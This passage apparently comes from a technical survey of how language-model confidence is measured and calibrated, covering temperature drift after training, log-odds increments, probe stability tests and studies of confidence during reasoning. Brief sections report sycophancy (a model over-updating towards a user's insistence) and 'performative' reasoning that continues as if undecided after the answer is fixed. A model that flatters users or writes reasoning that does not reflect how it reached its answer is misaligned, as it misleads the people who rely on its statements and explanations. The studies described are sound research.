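Sometimes even the direction of the correction differs. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a system that asks questions to reach a medical diagnosis or identify a murderer. A language model labels possibilities as "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely", and the system converts the labels to numbers and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each model and task, Echarghaoui and colleagues left out each case in turn, fitted T on the others and applied it to that case.

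All five models needed a T above 1 on the diagnoses, where scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 1.4 to 6.0. Three of these models also worked on the murder cases, and all three needed a T below 1 there. Using a temperature fitted on the diagnoses would have made their underconfidence worse. These probabilities come from a chain of verbal judgments, and the rule for combining the judgments may explain the reversal, so the size of the effect may differ for P(True).

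Khan and Misri found temperature errors in both directions within a single model, Laya, which outputs probabilities directly. Laya's software already applies a temperature that depends on the type of question and the number of options. It applied 0.50 to one group of questions, when the best value was about 2.10, and it applied 1.76, which was too high, to questions with three to five options. A single temperature for all of Laya's answers would therefore have been a compromise between opposite errors.

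The right correction also depends on the prompt. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, adding 20 examples to the prompt improved calibration but not AUROC. The examples must therefore have changed the readings' scale or offset much more than their ranking, so a correction fitted without them would not have suited the longer prompt.

A change of language can make a calibrated decision rule fail in the same way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used English requests to choose a confidence threshold above which Jev's answers should be at least 95% accurate. The threshold met this target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Thresholds that had worked on clean text also failed on text with ordinary typing errors. These results concern thresholds rather than a fitted T, and some of the loss may come from poorer ranking, which a new temperature would not fix.

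### Further training

Developers often keep training a model after release, so a temperature can go out of date even if the task and prompt stay the same. Sumit and colleagues studied this by training Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions for five rounds, with the model answering the questions again each round. They tested each version on the 600 multiple-choice questions, using the temperature they had fitted to the original model.

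Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7% and from 0.711 to 0.704. But average corrected confidence, which had matched accuracy at the start, ended up 4.9 percentage points above it. Raw ECE showed little of this change, rising by only 0.015, because the original model's uncorrected confidence already averaged 96% and could not rise much further.

So the training mostly changed the temperature, not how well the model's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The exception was the most confident fifth of answers, where accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, a drop that rescaling would not reverse.

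Learning from one's own answers does not have to cause overconfidence. If a model samples an answer y with probability p(y) and trains on it once, the average change is proportional to

sum over y of p(y) × gradient of ln p(y) = gradient of the sum of p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The experiment departed from this ideal in two ways. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling left out unlikely tokens. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell by 60% over four rounds. When Sumit and colleagues removed both departures, it stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

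They also tried several changes to the training that researchers have proposed against this kind of decline. Here "drift" is average confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, using the original temperature:

| Training | AUROC | Drift | ECE with the original T | ECE with a new T, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
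| Less weight on tokens the model already predicts confidently | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Rewarding entropy kept the original temperature valid but did not clearly improve the ranking. Giving less weight to confident tokens improved the ranking but made the model underconfident, which a new temperature largely corrected. A single ECE figure would have mixed these two effects.

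### Choosing a temperature without labels

The last column of that table comes from a method that needs no new labels. Sumit and colleagues chose the T at which the new model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the original model after calibration. For all but one type of training, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting T with labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, the ECE was 0.247 with the old temperature, 0.057 with the matched one and 0.059 with one fitted to labels.

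Matching the old entropy works here because accuracy barely changed, so the right average confidence barely changed either. If training had taught the model many new facts, its confidence should have risen, and matching the old entropy would have held it down. The method also needs an earlier version of the model whose calibration someone has checked with labels.

*Thermometer*, by Shen and colleagues, predicts the temperature for a new task using only the task's prompts. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of each prompt and outputs a temperature, and the average over the prompts becomes the T for that task. Shen and colleagues train the network on several other tasks with labelled answers, adjusting it to make the right answers as likely as possible at the predicted temperatures.

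On 1,533 law questions with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, Thermometer had a lower calibration error than other methods of similar speed. It added about 0.5% to the running time, while methods that run the model several times were much slower. A network that Shen and colleagues trained for the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 70B model in the same family. Using one temperature per task worked better than using a separate one for each question.

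Thermometer still has to estimate a model's overconfidence on a new task by comparing its prompts with those of the training tasks, so Shen and colleagues claim only that it carries over to similar tasks. Because it outputs only a temperature, it cannot correct a lean toward True or False or a change in the share of true claims. The only direct check for either is a small labelled sample from the new task.

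## What does a change in the reading tell that a single reading does not?

A single reading combines the model's response to a claim with the probe's own bias. Subtracting one reading from another removes whatever bias the two share. The difference shows whether a change of context raised or lowered the reading, and comparing it with the differences for other claims shows how strong the effect was. Neither result requires labelled examples.

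### Levels and increments

A level is one reading of a claim in one context. An increment is the difference between two readings of the same claim in two contexts:

increment = z after − z before

Suppose the log-odds for "Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar" are 1.2 when the prompt contains only the claim, and 3.1 when the prompt mentions before the claim that Myanmar's parliament meets in Naypyidaw. These two values are the levels, and their difference, 1.9, is the increment.

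A stable increment keeps its sign and roughly its size when irrelevant details of the probe vary, such as its wording or the order of the labels. This is a working definition, since the term has no settled meaning in the literature. The increment is a difference in log-odds and has several names, including "log Bayes factor" in *Forbidden Facts* (2023) and "log-odds update" in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025).

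Bayes' rule explains the interest in this quantity. In log-odds, it reads

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln( P(text if the claim is true) / P(text if it is false) )

The last term is the strength of the evidence. For a perfect Bayesian reasoner, the increment equals this term, whatever the starting level.

One could instead ask the model directly how strong the evidence is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tried this with a forecasting system, and the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign. It worked better to ask the model to score separately how typical the evidence would be under each outcome, and then compare the two scores.

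### What cancels in a difference

Write a reading as z = s + b, where s responds to the claim and its context and b is the probe's fixed bias. Then

increment = (s after + b) − (s before + b) = s after − s before

If a model has a fixed bias of 1.5 towards "True", both readings are 1.5 too high, but the change between them is correct. Unlike label swapping, subtracting one reading from the other also removes this bias.

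The argument assumes that bias adds to the log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of a personality, such as a narcissistic one, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied the number of example answers in the prompt and steered the model by pushing its activations in a fixed direction. In their formula, steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. This makes an additive bias plausible, although a steering vector is different from a label preference.

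*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) assumes instead that position bias adds a fixed amount to the probability, and proves that averaging probabilities over all rotations of the options then cancels the bias exactly. If this assumption holds, one should subtract probabilities rather than log-odds. But it can't hold over the whole range. A bias that adds 6 percentage points at 80% cannot add 6 at 98%, because probabilities stop at 100%, while log-odds have no upper limit.

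Temperature has an equally simple effect:

corrected increment = (z after / T) − (z before / T) = increment / T

Because T is positive and the same for every claim, the correction changes only the absolute size of increments, not their signs, ranking or ratios. Imran and colleagues, for example, compare observed increments with those that Bayes' rule requires. They report a correlation, which a common T would leave unchanged, and a slope, which it would divide by T.

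The offset in Platt scaling and the adjustment for a different share of true claims also cancel, because each adds the same amount to both readings. This is useful because these offsets often fail to carry over to new data. Isotonic regression doesn't allow the same cancellation, since its steps can turn equal increments into unequal ones.

However, this comparison is valid only if both contexts need the same temperature T. Suppose the raw log-odds rise from 2 with a short prompt to 3 with a long one, but the right temperature is 1 for the short prompt and 2 for the long one. The corrected log-odds fall from 2 to 1.5, so the raw change has the wrong sign.

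### Which unit to report

The following table compares three increments, before and after a correction with T = 2.5:

| Log-odds | Log-odds gain, T = 1 | P(True) gain, T = 1 | Log-odds gain, T = 2.5 | P(True) gain, T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 1.6 points | 0.8 | 8.5 points |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 38 points | 0.8 | 19 points |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 points | 0.08 | 2.0 points |

At either temperature, the first two claims gain as much as each other in log-odds. In probability, the second gains about 25 times as much as the first at T = 1, but only 2.2 times as much at T = 2.5. The ranking can also change, as it does for the third claim, which gains more probability than the first before the correction but less after it.

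Increments should therefore be reported in log-odds, together with the two levels and the base of the logarithm. An increase from 99% to 99.9999% is 4 in base 10, which *Forbidden Facts* uses, and 9.2 in natural logarithms.

We still need a fitted T to know the absolute size of an increment. An increment of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 if the readings are already calibrated, but by only 2.2 if the right temperature is 2.5. Uncertainty about T also makes the corrected increment uncertain. In the earlier example of 100 labelled claims, the 95% interval for T was 2.1 to 4.5, so an increment of 2 could be from 0.44 to 0.95 after correction.

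When a decision depends on a probability threshold, the corrected levels matter more than the increment. At T = 2.5, the first claim in the table goes from 83% to 92%, which would cross a threshold of 90%.

### How much error do two readings share?

A constant bias cancels completely, but error that varies from claim to claim cancels only to the extent that both readings contain it. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, analyse this for a related measure. They don't ask the model whether a claim is true. They compare the probability of the claim's own words after a prompt that describes factual statements and after one that describes non-factual statements:

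evidence = ln P(claim after factual prompt) − ln P(claim after non-factual prompt)

Rare words and awkward phrasing make a claim less probable after either prompt, so much of their effect should cancel. If the two errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the difference = σ √( 2(1 − ρ) )

If two probe readings each have a random error of σ, and those errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference between the readings has an error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.45σ at a correlation of 0.9, but 1.41σ with no correlation, which is more than the error of either reading alone. Subtraction therefore reduces the random error only if the correlation is above 0.5.

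Srey and colleagues tested their measure on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They used 12 pairs of models, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the factual prompt | 0.631 | 0.290 |
| Log-probability after the non-factual prompt | 0.603 | 0.293 |
| Difference | 0.689 | 0.145 |
| Difference, converted to a probability | 0.689 | 0.115 |
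| P(True) | 0.694 | 0.206 |

The difference ranks claims better than either part alone, which suggests that the two parts share error. The AUROC is better evidence here than the ECE, because Srey and colleagues had to rescale the first three scores to between 0 and 1 before computing an ECE.

Compared with P(True), the contrast improved calibration but did not improve ranking on average. Some of the calibration gain is less impressive than it looks. In Hindi and Thai the ECE was only about 0.06, but the AUROC was about 0.6 or lower and the Brier score was close to the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would give. Srey and colleagues attribute part of the low ECE to scores bunched in the middle.

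### Testing stability

To test whether an increment is stable, the experimenter takes both readings under each variant of the probe and subtracts within the variant. The variants should include paraphrases, both label orders and some irrelevant added text. Here are hypothetical results for the claim about Naypyidaw:

| Variant of the probe | z before | z after | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, A means True | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
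| Original, A means False | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reworded, A means True | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Reworded, A means False | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Irrelevant paragraph, A means True | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Irrelevant paragraph, A means False | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The first level is unstable, ranging from 0.0 to 1.9 (50% to 87% in probability) with a standard deviation of 0.75. The six increments average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and none is negative. A report of this test should give the average, the spread and the share of sign reversals.

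A reversal means little when the increments are close to zero, because small random errors can then change the sign. Six matching signs are reasonably strong evidence of a direction, since six independent coin tosses would all agree only about 3% of the time. However, variants that share a wording are not fully independent.

The experimenter also needs to decide in advance how much spread is acceptable. Xia and colleagues call a confidence measure robust if the readings from any two equivalent prompts differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The same rule works for increments, and it is stricter than a limit on the standard deviation because one outlying variant is enough to violate it.

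A control that replaces the evidence with irrelevant text of the same length also helps. If the irrelevant text raises the log-odds by 0.4, only about 1.5 of the 1.9 increase comes from the information about Naypyidaw in the evidence.

### Checking that the probe responds

A probe that returned 3.0 for every claim in every context would have no spread and no sign reversals, but it couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that the usual measures can miss this kind of failure. They gave 100,000 questions a random difficulty and drew ten answers to each, with harder questions more likely to get wrong answers. One confidence score was the chance of a right answer to the question, so it was the same for right and wrong answers to that question. It still had an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and perfect stability.

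A stability test therefore needs a companion test in which the reading ought to move. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, ran both kinds. Dixon built scenarios in which the correct probabilities of three possible states followed exactly from the evidence. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and one that the paper lists as GPT-4.0-mini. Dixon read the probabilities they gave to three codes, one per state, and applied a correction fitted on other scenarios. The results were:

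| Change to the prompt | What Dixon measured | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | share of estimates within a preset margin | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions | share of estimates within a preset margin | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Evidence removed | increase in error | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | average shift in raw probabilities | 0.047 | 0.072 |
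| Contradictory evidence | average shift in raw probabilities | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| Contradictory evidence | share of estimates that moved the right way | 95.8% | 100% |

The estimates were mostly stable under paraphrasing but less so when only the order of the information changed. Contradictory evidence shifted the raw probabilities more than three times as far as an irrelevant sentence did. Removing the evidence increased the error by far more than the usual error on held-out scenarios, which was about 0.04 on the same scale.

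These tests were small, with 24 scenarios for the first three rows and 12 for the others. They also don't quite test whether increments are stable, because Dixon varied the wording and the evidence separately and did not repeat the contradictions under each wording. We therefore can't tell whether a paraphrase would have changed the size of the response.

Dixon also gives a formula that connects stability with responsiveness. If every reading is within δ of what it should be, and the readings move by at least c for each unit of change in the correct log-odds, then the error in the log-odds recovered from a reading is at most 2δ/c. With δ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. Halving the responsiveness c raises the limit to 0.4, as does doubling the noise δ.

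### When the bias changes with the context

If the bias differs between the two contexts, it no longer cancels:

increment = (s after − s before) + (b after − b before)

Experiments with Qwen1.5 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters show how misleading changes in the reading can be. The models reasoned step by step through arithmetic questions with three options. The experimenter cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added "The answer is" and read the probabilities of A, B and C, hoping to track how the models' confidence changed.

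But the models preferred some letters regardless of the question. With no reasoning in the prompt, the smallest model chose C on 74% of the questions and B on the rest. The preferred letter sometimes changed with the number of sentences of reasoning in the prompt. The experimenter then trained classifiers to predict the intermediate readings from the models' activations. The first results looked promising, and the predictions even split into two groups that came together abruptly partway through the reasoning. Most of this signal came from the shifting letter preference. When the experimenter rebalanced the data to remove it, the classifiers did little better than chance until the reasoning had reached the answer.

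Swapping the labels in both contexts helps prevent a change in label preference from being mistaken for a change in the model's response to the claim. Suppose a model leans towards A by 0.6 before the added text and towards B by 0.6 after it, while its response to the claim stays the same. The increment is −1.2 when A means True and +1.2 when A means False. The average is zero, and the stability test would detect the sign reversal.

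Swapping cannot help if the added text changes the model's bias towards the word "True" itself. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general tendency for words in the context to become more likely as the next token. An added passage containing the word "true" might therefore raise P(True) without giving any reason to accept the claim. The paper does not test true/false probes, but leaving the label words out of the added text is an easy precaution. Probing the negated claim in both contexts would also cancel this change in bias if it affects both wordings equally.

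Even irrelevant text can raise confidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to state its confidence in unfinished solutions it had written to mathematics problems, keeping the solutions identical while varying the amount of irrelevant text before the problem. The model gave its highest rating to 62.0% of the solutions with no irrelevant text, 68.0% with 128 tokens of it, and 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. These are verbalized confidences, and P(True) might react differently, but the result shows why the control text should be as long as the evidence it replaces.

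### Saturated readings

Increments also become unreliable when the readings are extreme. Rounding to two decimals can hide an increment of 3.5, from log-odds of 5.5 to 9, because both probabilities round to 1.00. Even with four decimals, a single rounding step from 0.9998 to 0.9999 is an increment of 0.69. If a provider's token list omits the weaker label in both contexts, the increment could be positive or negative.

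Exact log-odds remove the rounding problem, but the same evidence may still move an extreme reading less than a moderate one. Evidence that adds 2 to a reading of 0 might add only 0.3 to a reading of 12, if the gap between the two logits rarely grows much beyond 12. Comparing claims that start at similar readings reduces this risk.

### Persuasion without evidence

A change in the reading measures how much a text moved it, which may differ from how much the text should have moved it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes contexts in which someone deliberately tries to change the model's position from those in which the model only reads or does research. It defines a belief shift in both cases as the change between answers without and with the added context, so the size of the shift cannot show which kind of context caused it.

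Separating persuasion from evidence requires an estimate of how far the reading should have moved. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), calculates this estimate with Bayes' rule. It combines the probability of the claim before the new information with the probability of that information if the claim is true and if it is false, then compares the result with the model's actual answer.

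Suppose users insist that a claim is true for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. When a user insists, the model's log-odds that the claim is true should rise by ln(0.6 / 0.3), or 0.69. If they rise by 2.5, the excess is 1.8. This comparison depends on the absolute size of the rise, so the log-odds must first be divided by a temperature. With T = 2.5, the corrected rise is 1.0 and the excess is 0.3.

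A model's role in a conversation can also affect the result. Samanta and colleagues found that models judging a social conflict favoured the user more when they took part in the conversation than when they only observed the same evidence.

### An increment does not say whether a claim is probably true

If a claim's log-odds rise from −6 to −4, the increment is +2, but P(True) is still only 2%. Another claim's log-odds can fall from 4 to 2 while its P(True) remains as high as 88%. Even a large, stable increment doesn't show that a claim has become more likely to be true, because the added text may be false.

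The probability of a claim depends on the level of the reading, so everything that cancelled in the subtraction matters again, including the bias and the share of true claims. To turn their contrast into a probability, Srey and colleagues assumed that half the statements were true, then varied the real share from 10% to 90%. The ECE rose from about 0.1 with balanced data to 0.4 at the extremes. Supplying the correct share reduced the ECE to as little as 0.04 and left the AUROC unchanged.

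## What have measured changes in confidence shown?

When experimenters measure a model's confidence repeatedly, the measured confidence usually moves in the direction of new evidence, but often by the wrong amount. As a model reasons, its measured confidence also tends to rise for whichever answer it is about to give, whether or not that answer is correct. Most of these experiments measured the probabilities of answer options or of the words in the answer, and few used true/false labels, so the results may not carry over to P(True).

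### Early answers during reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early a reasoning model settles on its answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B four-option multiple-choice questions and, at many points in the reasoning, tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. First, they forced an answer by cutting the reasoning off, asking for the answer and applying the softmax to the logits of the four letters. Second, they trained a classifier to predict the letter from the model's activations. Third, they had a separate language model read the text so far and name the answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

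The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers and the classifier predicted the final answer well from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues also compared how fast the accuracies rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes for forced answers and the text reader differed by 0.505 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.334 and 0.185.

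Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues as if the question were open although the answer is already fixed. But some of the hesitation in the text apparently reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the classifier gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. One of the less certain traces was about what a line of Python would print. The classifier reached 90% for the Python 2 answer, then switched when the text turned to how Python 3 differs.

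The timing of such changes was harder to determine. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered in its text about twice as often in the ten steps after the classifier's confidence jumped 20% as it did elsewhere. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in its text before the jump. The results also varied substantially with the window length and the minimum jump size.

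These accuracy curves are averages over many questions, so they don't show the size of the change for any one claim. They also measure agreement with the model's final answer, which may be wrong.

### Confidence that rises for wrong answers too

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had Qwen3-VL-8B write reasoning traces for MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. After each token of a trace, they computed the probability of the answer the model eventually gave and subtracted that answer's probability without any reasoning. The average increase was almost the same for right and wrong answers throughout the trace.

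Welch and colleagues propose that this happens because once the reasoning text supports "3 inches", the model can easily predict "3 inches", whether or not it is right. To test this, they took 3,900 everyday-knowledge questions from the OK-VQA dataset and masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning. They measured how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, the ratio was 0.522 without reasoning and 0.115 with it, and masking the answer raised it only to 0.200, perhaps because reasoning can imply an answer without stating it and masking may also damage a calculation.

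The same study included a close relative of P(True) with the labels "yes" and "no", which held up better. These are the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Questions | Answer's own probability, no reasoning | Answer's own probability, with reasoning | Yes/no probe, no reasoning | Yes/no probe, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.473 | 0.557 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
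| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.465 | 0.441 |
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.709 | 0.314 |

Reasoning lowered the ratio for the answer's own probability on all four sets, but it clearly lowered the ratio for the yes/no probe only on pet breeds. The yes/no readings also showed no general rise in confidence. One likely reason is that the yes/no prompt contained the question, the image and the answer but not the original reasoning, and the model wrote fresh reasoning before judging. A probe that leaves the original reasoning in the prompt may behave differently. However, the yes/no probe's ratio was lower on all four sets for a version of the model that its developers had trained to reason than for the ordinary version. On MathVista, it was 0.291 compared with 0.473.

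### Steady gains in the correct answer

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They split mathematical reasoning into steps, added the words "So the final answer is" after each one, and computed the log-probability of the correct answer. The gain from a step is

gain = ln P(correct answer after the step) − ln P(correct answer before the step)

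In models including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, traces that ended in the right answer had a higher share of steps with a positive gain. Among those traces, the share was higher when another language model, GPT-5, judged the reasoning coherent than when it judged it spurious. When GPT-5 judged which of two steps from one solution was more important, it picked the step with the larger gain more often than chance. In one example, the step that introduced a formula for the roots of a cubic equation had a gain of 4.83, which multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 125.

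The two findings are compatible because the studies tracked different answers. Yoon and colleagues tracked the correct answer, while Welch and colleagues tracked the one the model ended up giving. Suppose a model starts with 50% for Canberra and 45% for Sydney as the capital of Australia, and we collect one trace that ends in each:

| Trace ends in | P(Canberra) | P(Sydney) | Change for the correct answer | Change for the model's own answer |
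|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.04 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Sydney | 0.50 to 0.08 | 0.45 to 0.90 | −0.42 | +0.45 |

In both traces, the model becomes more confident in the answer it is about to give. The probability of the correct answer separates the traces, but much of that separation arises because this probability must usually finish high when a trace ends in the right answer and low when it doesn't. In use, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so only the last column is available, and it does not separate the traces.

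The comparison between coherent and spurious reasoning does not have this problem, because all the traces it used ended in the right answer. It is better evidence that steady gains reflect the quality of the reasoning, although it depends on GPT-5's judgments.

Yoon and colleagues also prove that a step consistent with the correct answer has a gain of at least zero on average. By Bayes' rule, the gain equals

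gain = ln( P(step if the correct answer is given) / P(step) )

and the average of this over steps from a model that already knows the correct answer is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. But the same inequality gives the opposite result for a model that doesn't know the answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 50% and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 80% or lower it to 20%. The average log-probability then falls by 0.22. If the model knows the answer, it writes the helpful step 80% of the time, and the average rises by 0.19. So the theorem does not imply that ordinary reasoning should raise the probability of the correct answer. Both results also assume that the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule.

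The size of a gain also depends on the unit. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 45% to 90% are both gains of 0.69 in log-probability, since each doubles the probability. In log-odds, the gains are 0.70 and 2.4. Yoon and colleagues measured gains in log-probability, so changes near certainty count for less in their results than they would in log-odds.

They then used the gains as a training reward, alongside the usual reward for a correct final answer. One version rewarded the share of steps with a gain, and another rewarded the size of the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 49.6% with the usual reward alone, 51.0% with the first version and 52.6% with the second. Most of the second version's improvement came from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. The average improvement on the other four benchmarks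 was about 0.4 points.

### Early commitment and flawed reasoning

If a model has fixed its answer before it starts to reason, mistakes in the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such reasoning contains more mistakes. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers rather than by token probability. They cut each reasoning trace off at eleven evenly spaced points, sampled several answers at each and recorded how many agreed with the final answer.

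They then computed the rank correlation between agreement and position in the trace. A correlation of 0.4 or more counted as gradual confidence, and anything lower as premature. Another language model, o3-mini, checked each statement in the reasoning for flaws. These are the average numbers of flaws per trace:

| Questions | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
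| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and small on the other two. Its direction was the same at all cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.8 on every set except MuSR. Wrong answers do not fully explain the difference, because it also appears among correctly answered CSQA questions. With a cutoff of 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces for those questions had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. In one trace, the question asked what a person would dislike. The model wrote that he would probably favour option D, then answered A, which had made up at least 92% of the sampled answers at every checkpoint.

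A model that commits to an answer early can answer well even if its written reasoning is poor, because the answer does not depend on the text. Boppana and colleagues' results fit this. On easy questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the activation classifier reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Early commitment is therefore more a reason to doubt the reasoning as an explanation than to doubt the answer.

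The rank correlation has a weakness as a measure of early commitment. If agreement rises steadily from 90% to 100%, the correlation is 1, and the trace counts as gradual although the model was nearly certain from the start. Gai and colleagues checked their grouping with a second score that takes account of the size of the rise. It uses six checkpoints c0 to c5:

score = 0.5 c0 + 0.3 c1 + 0.1 c2 − 0.1 c3 − 0.3 c4 − 0.5 c5

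The score measures only change in the six readings. Its weights add up to zero, so adding a constant to every reading leaves the score the same. A steady rise from 0 to 1 scores −0.70, and a rise from 0.90 to 1 scores only −0.07. The two methods agreed on more than 87% of the traces.

Gai and colleagues then penalised high scores during training, counting how often the sampled answers matched the correct answer, as Yoon and colleagues did with probabilities. On hard arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1% with the penalty, and the share of flawed traces fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On easier puzzles, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

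The average score on the hard puzzles also fell from −0.018 to −0.298, which Gai and colleagues interpret as less premature confidence. Some of this drop must come from higher accuracy, because a trace that never finds the correct answer scores 0, the same as a trace that had it from the beginning. If all the wrong traces scored 0, the average among right ones would still have fallen from about −0.09 to −0.49, so accuracy alone probably does not explain the change. The training reward also gave wrong traces credit for reaching the correct answer partway through. When Gai and colleagues applied the reward only to traces that ended in the right answer, accuracy still improved by 24 points.

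### Sources, hints and coin flips

Changes that follow outside information are easier to interpret, because the experimenter controls that information. Kadavath and colleagues did an early experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained a model to predict, from a question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. They called this score P(IK), for "I know". It comes from an extra output of the network instead of true/false labels, and it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer.

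The model's P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, an increase of 2.8 in log-odds. On mathematical word problems, P(IK) rose with hints towards the solution. Good hints led to higher scores than bad ones, which shows that the score did not respond only to the presence of extra text.

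These results show the right direction but not whether the changes had the right size. The BayesBench experiments by Samanta and colleagues can test size, because in some of them Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. In the simplest one, a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next flip by choosing between the letters A and B. Samanta and colleagues average the readings over both letter orders. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

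P(heads) = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at first, the probability that the next flip is heads after 30 heads in 40 flips is 31/42, or 74%. The confidence of the seven models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually moved in the right direction. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

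Dividing the same flips into messages differently changed the readings. For Qwen 3B, the average distance from the correct probability was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 points with ten flips per message and 18.2 points with all 100 in one message. The larger models were less sensitive to whether the flips came in one long message or many short ones.

A second BayesBench task shows that larger models can be better at one estimate but worse at another that should depend on it. The models saw 50 ratings by an imaginary user, identified which of four profiles the user matched, and predicted the user's rating of one more item. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the models' estimates were from the Bayesian probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. From Qwen 3B to Qwen 32B, the distance for the profile fell from 61.3 to 47.3, but the distance for the rating rose from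 36.7 to 65.7. Some distance was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used more detailed profiles than the models saw. But all the models had the same information, so this does not explain why the distance for the rating grew.

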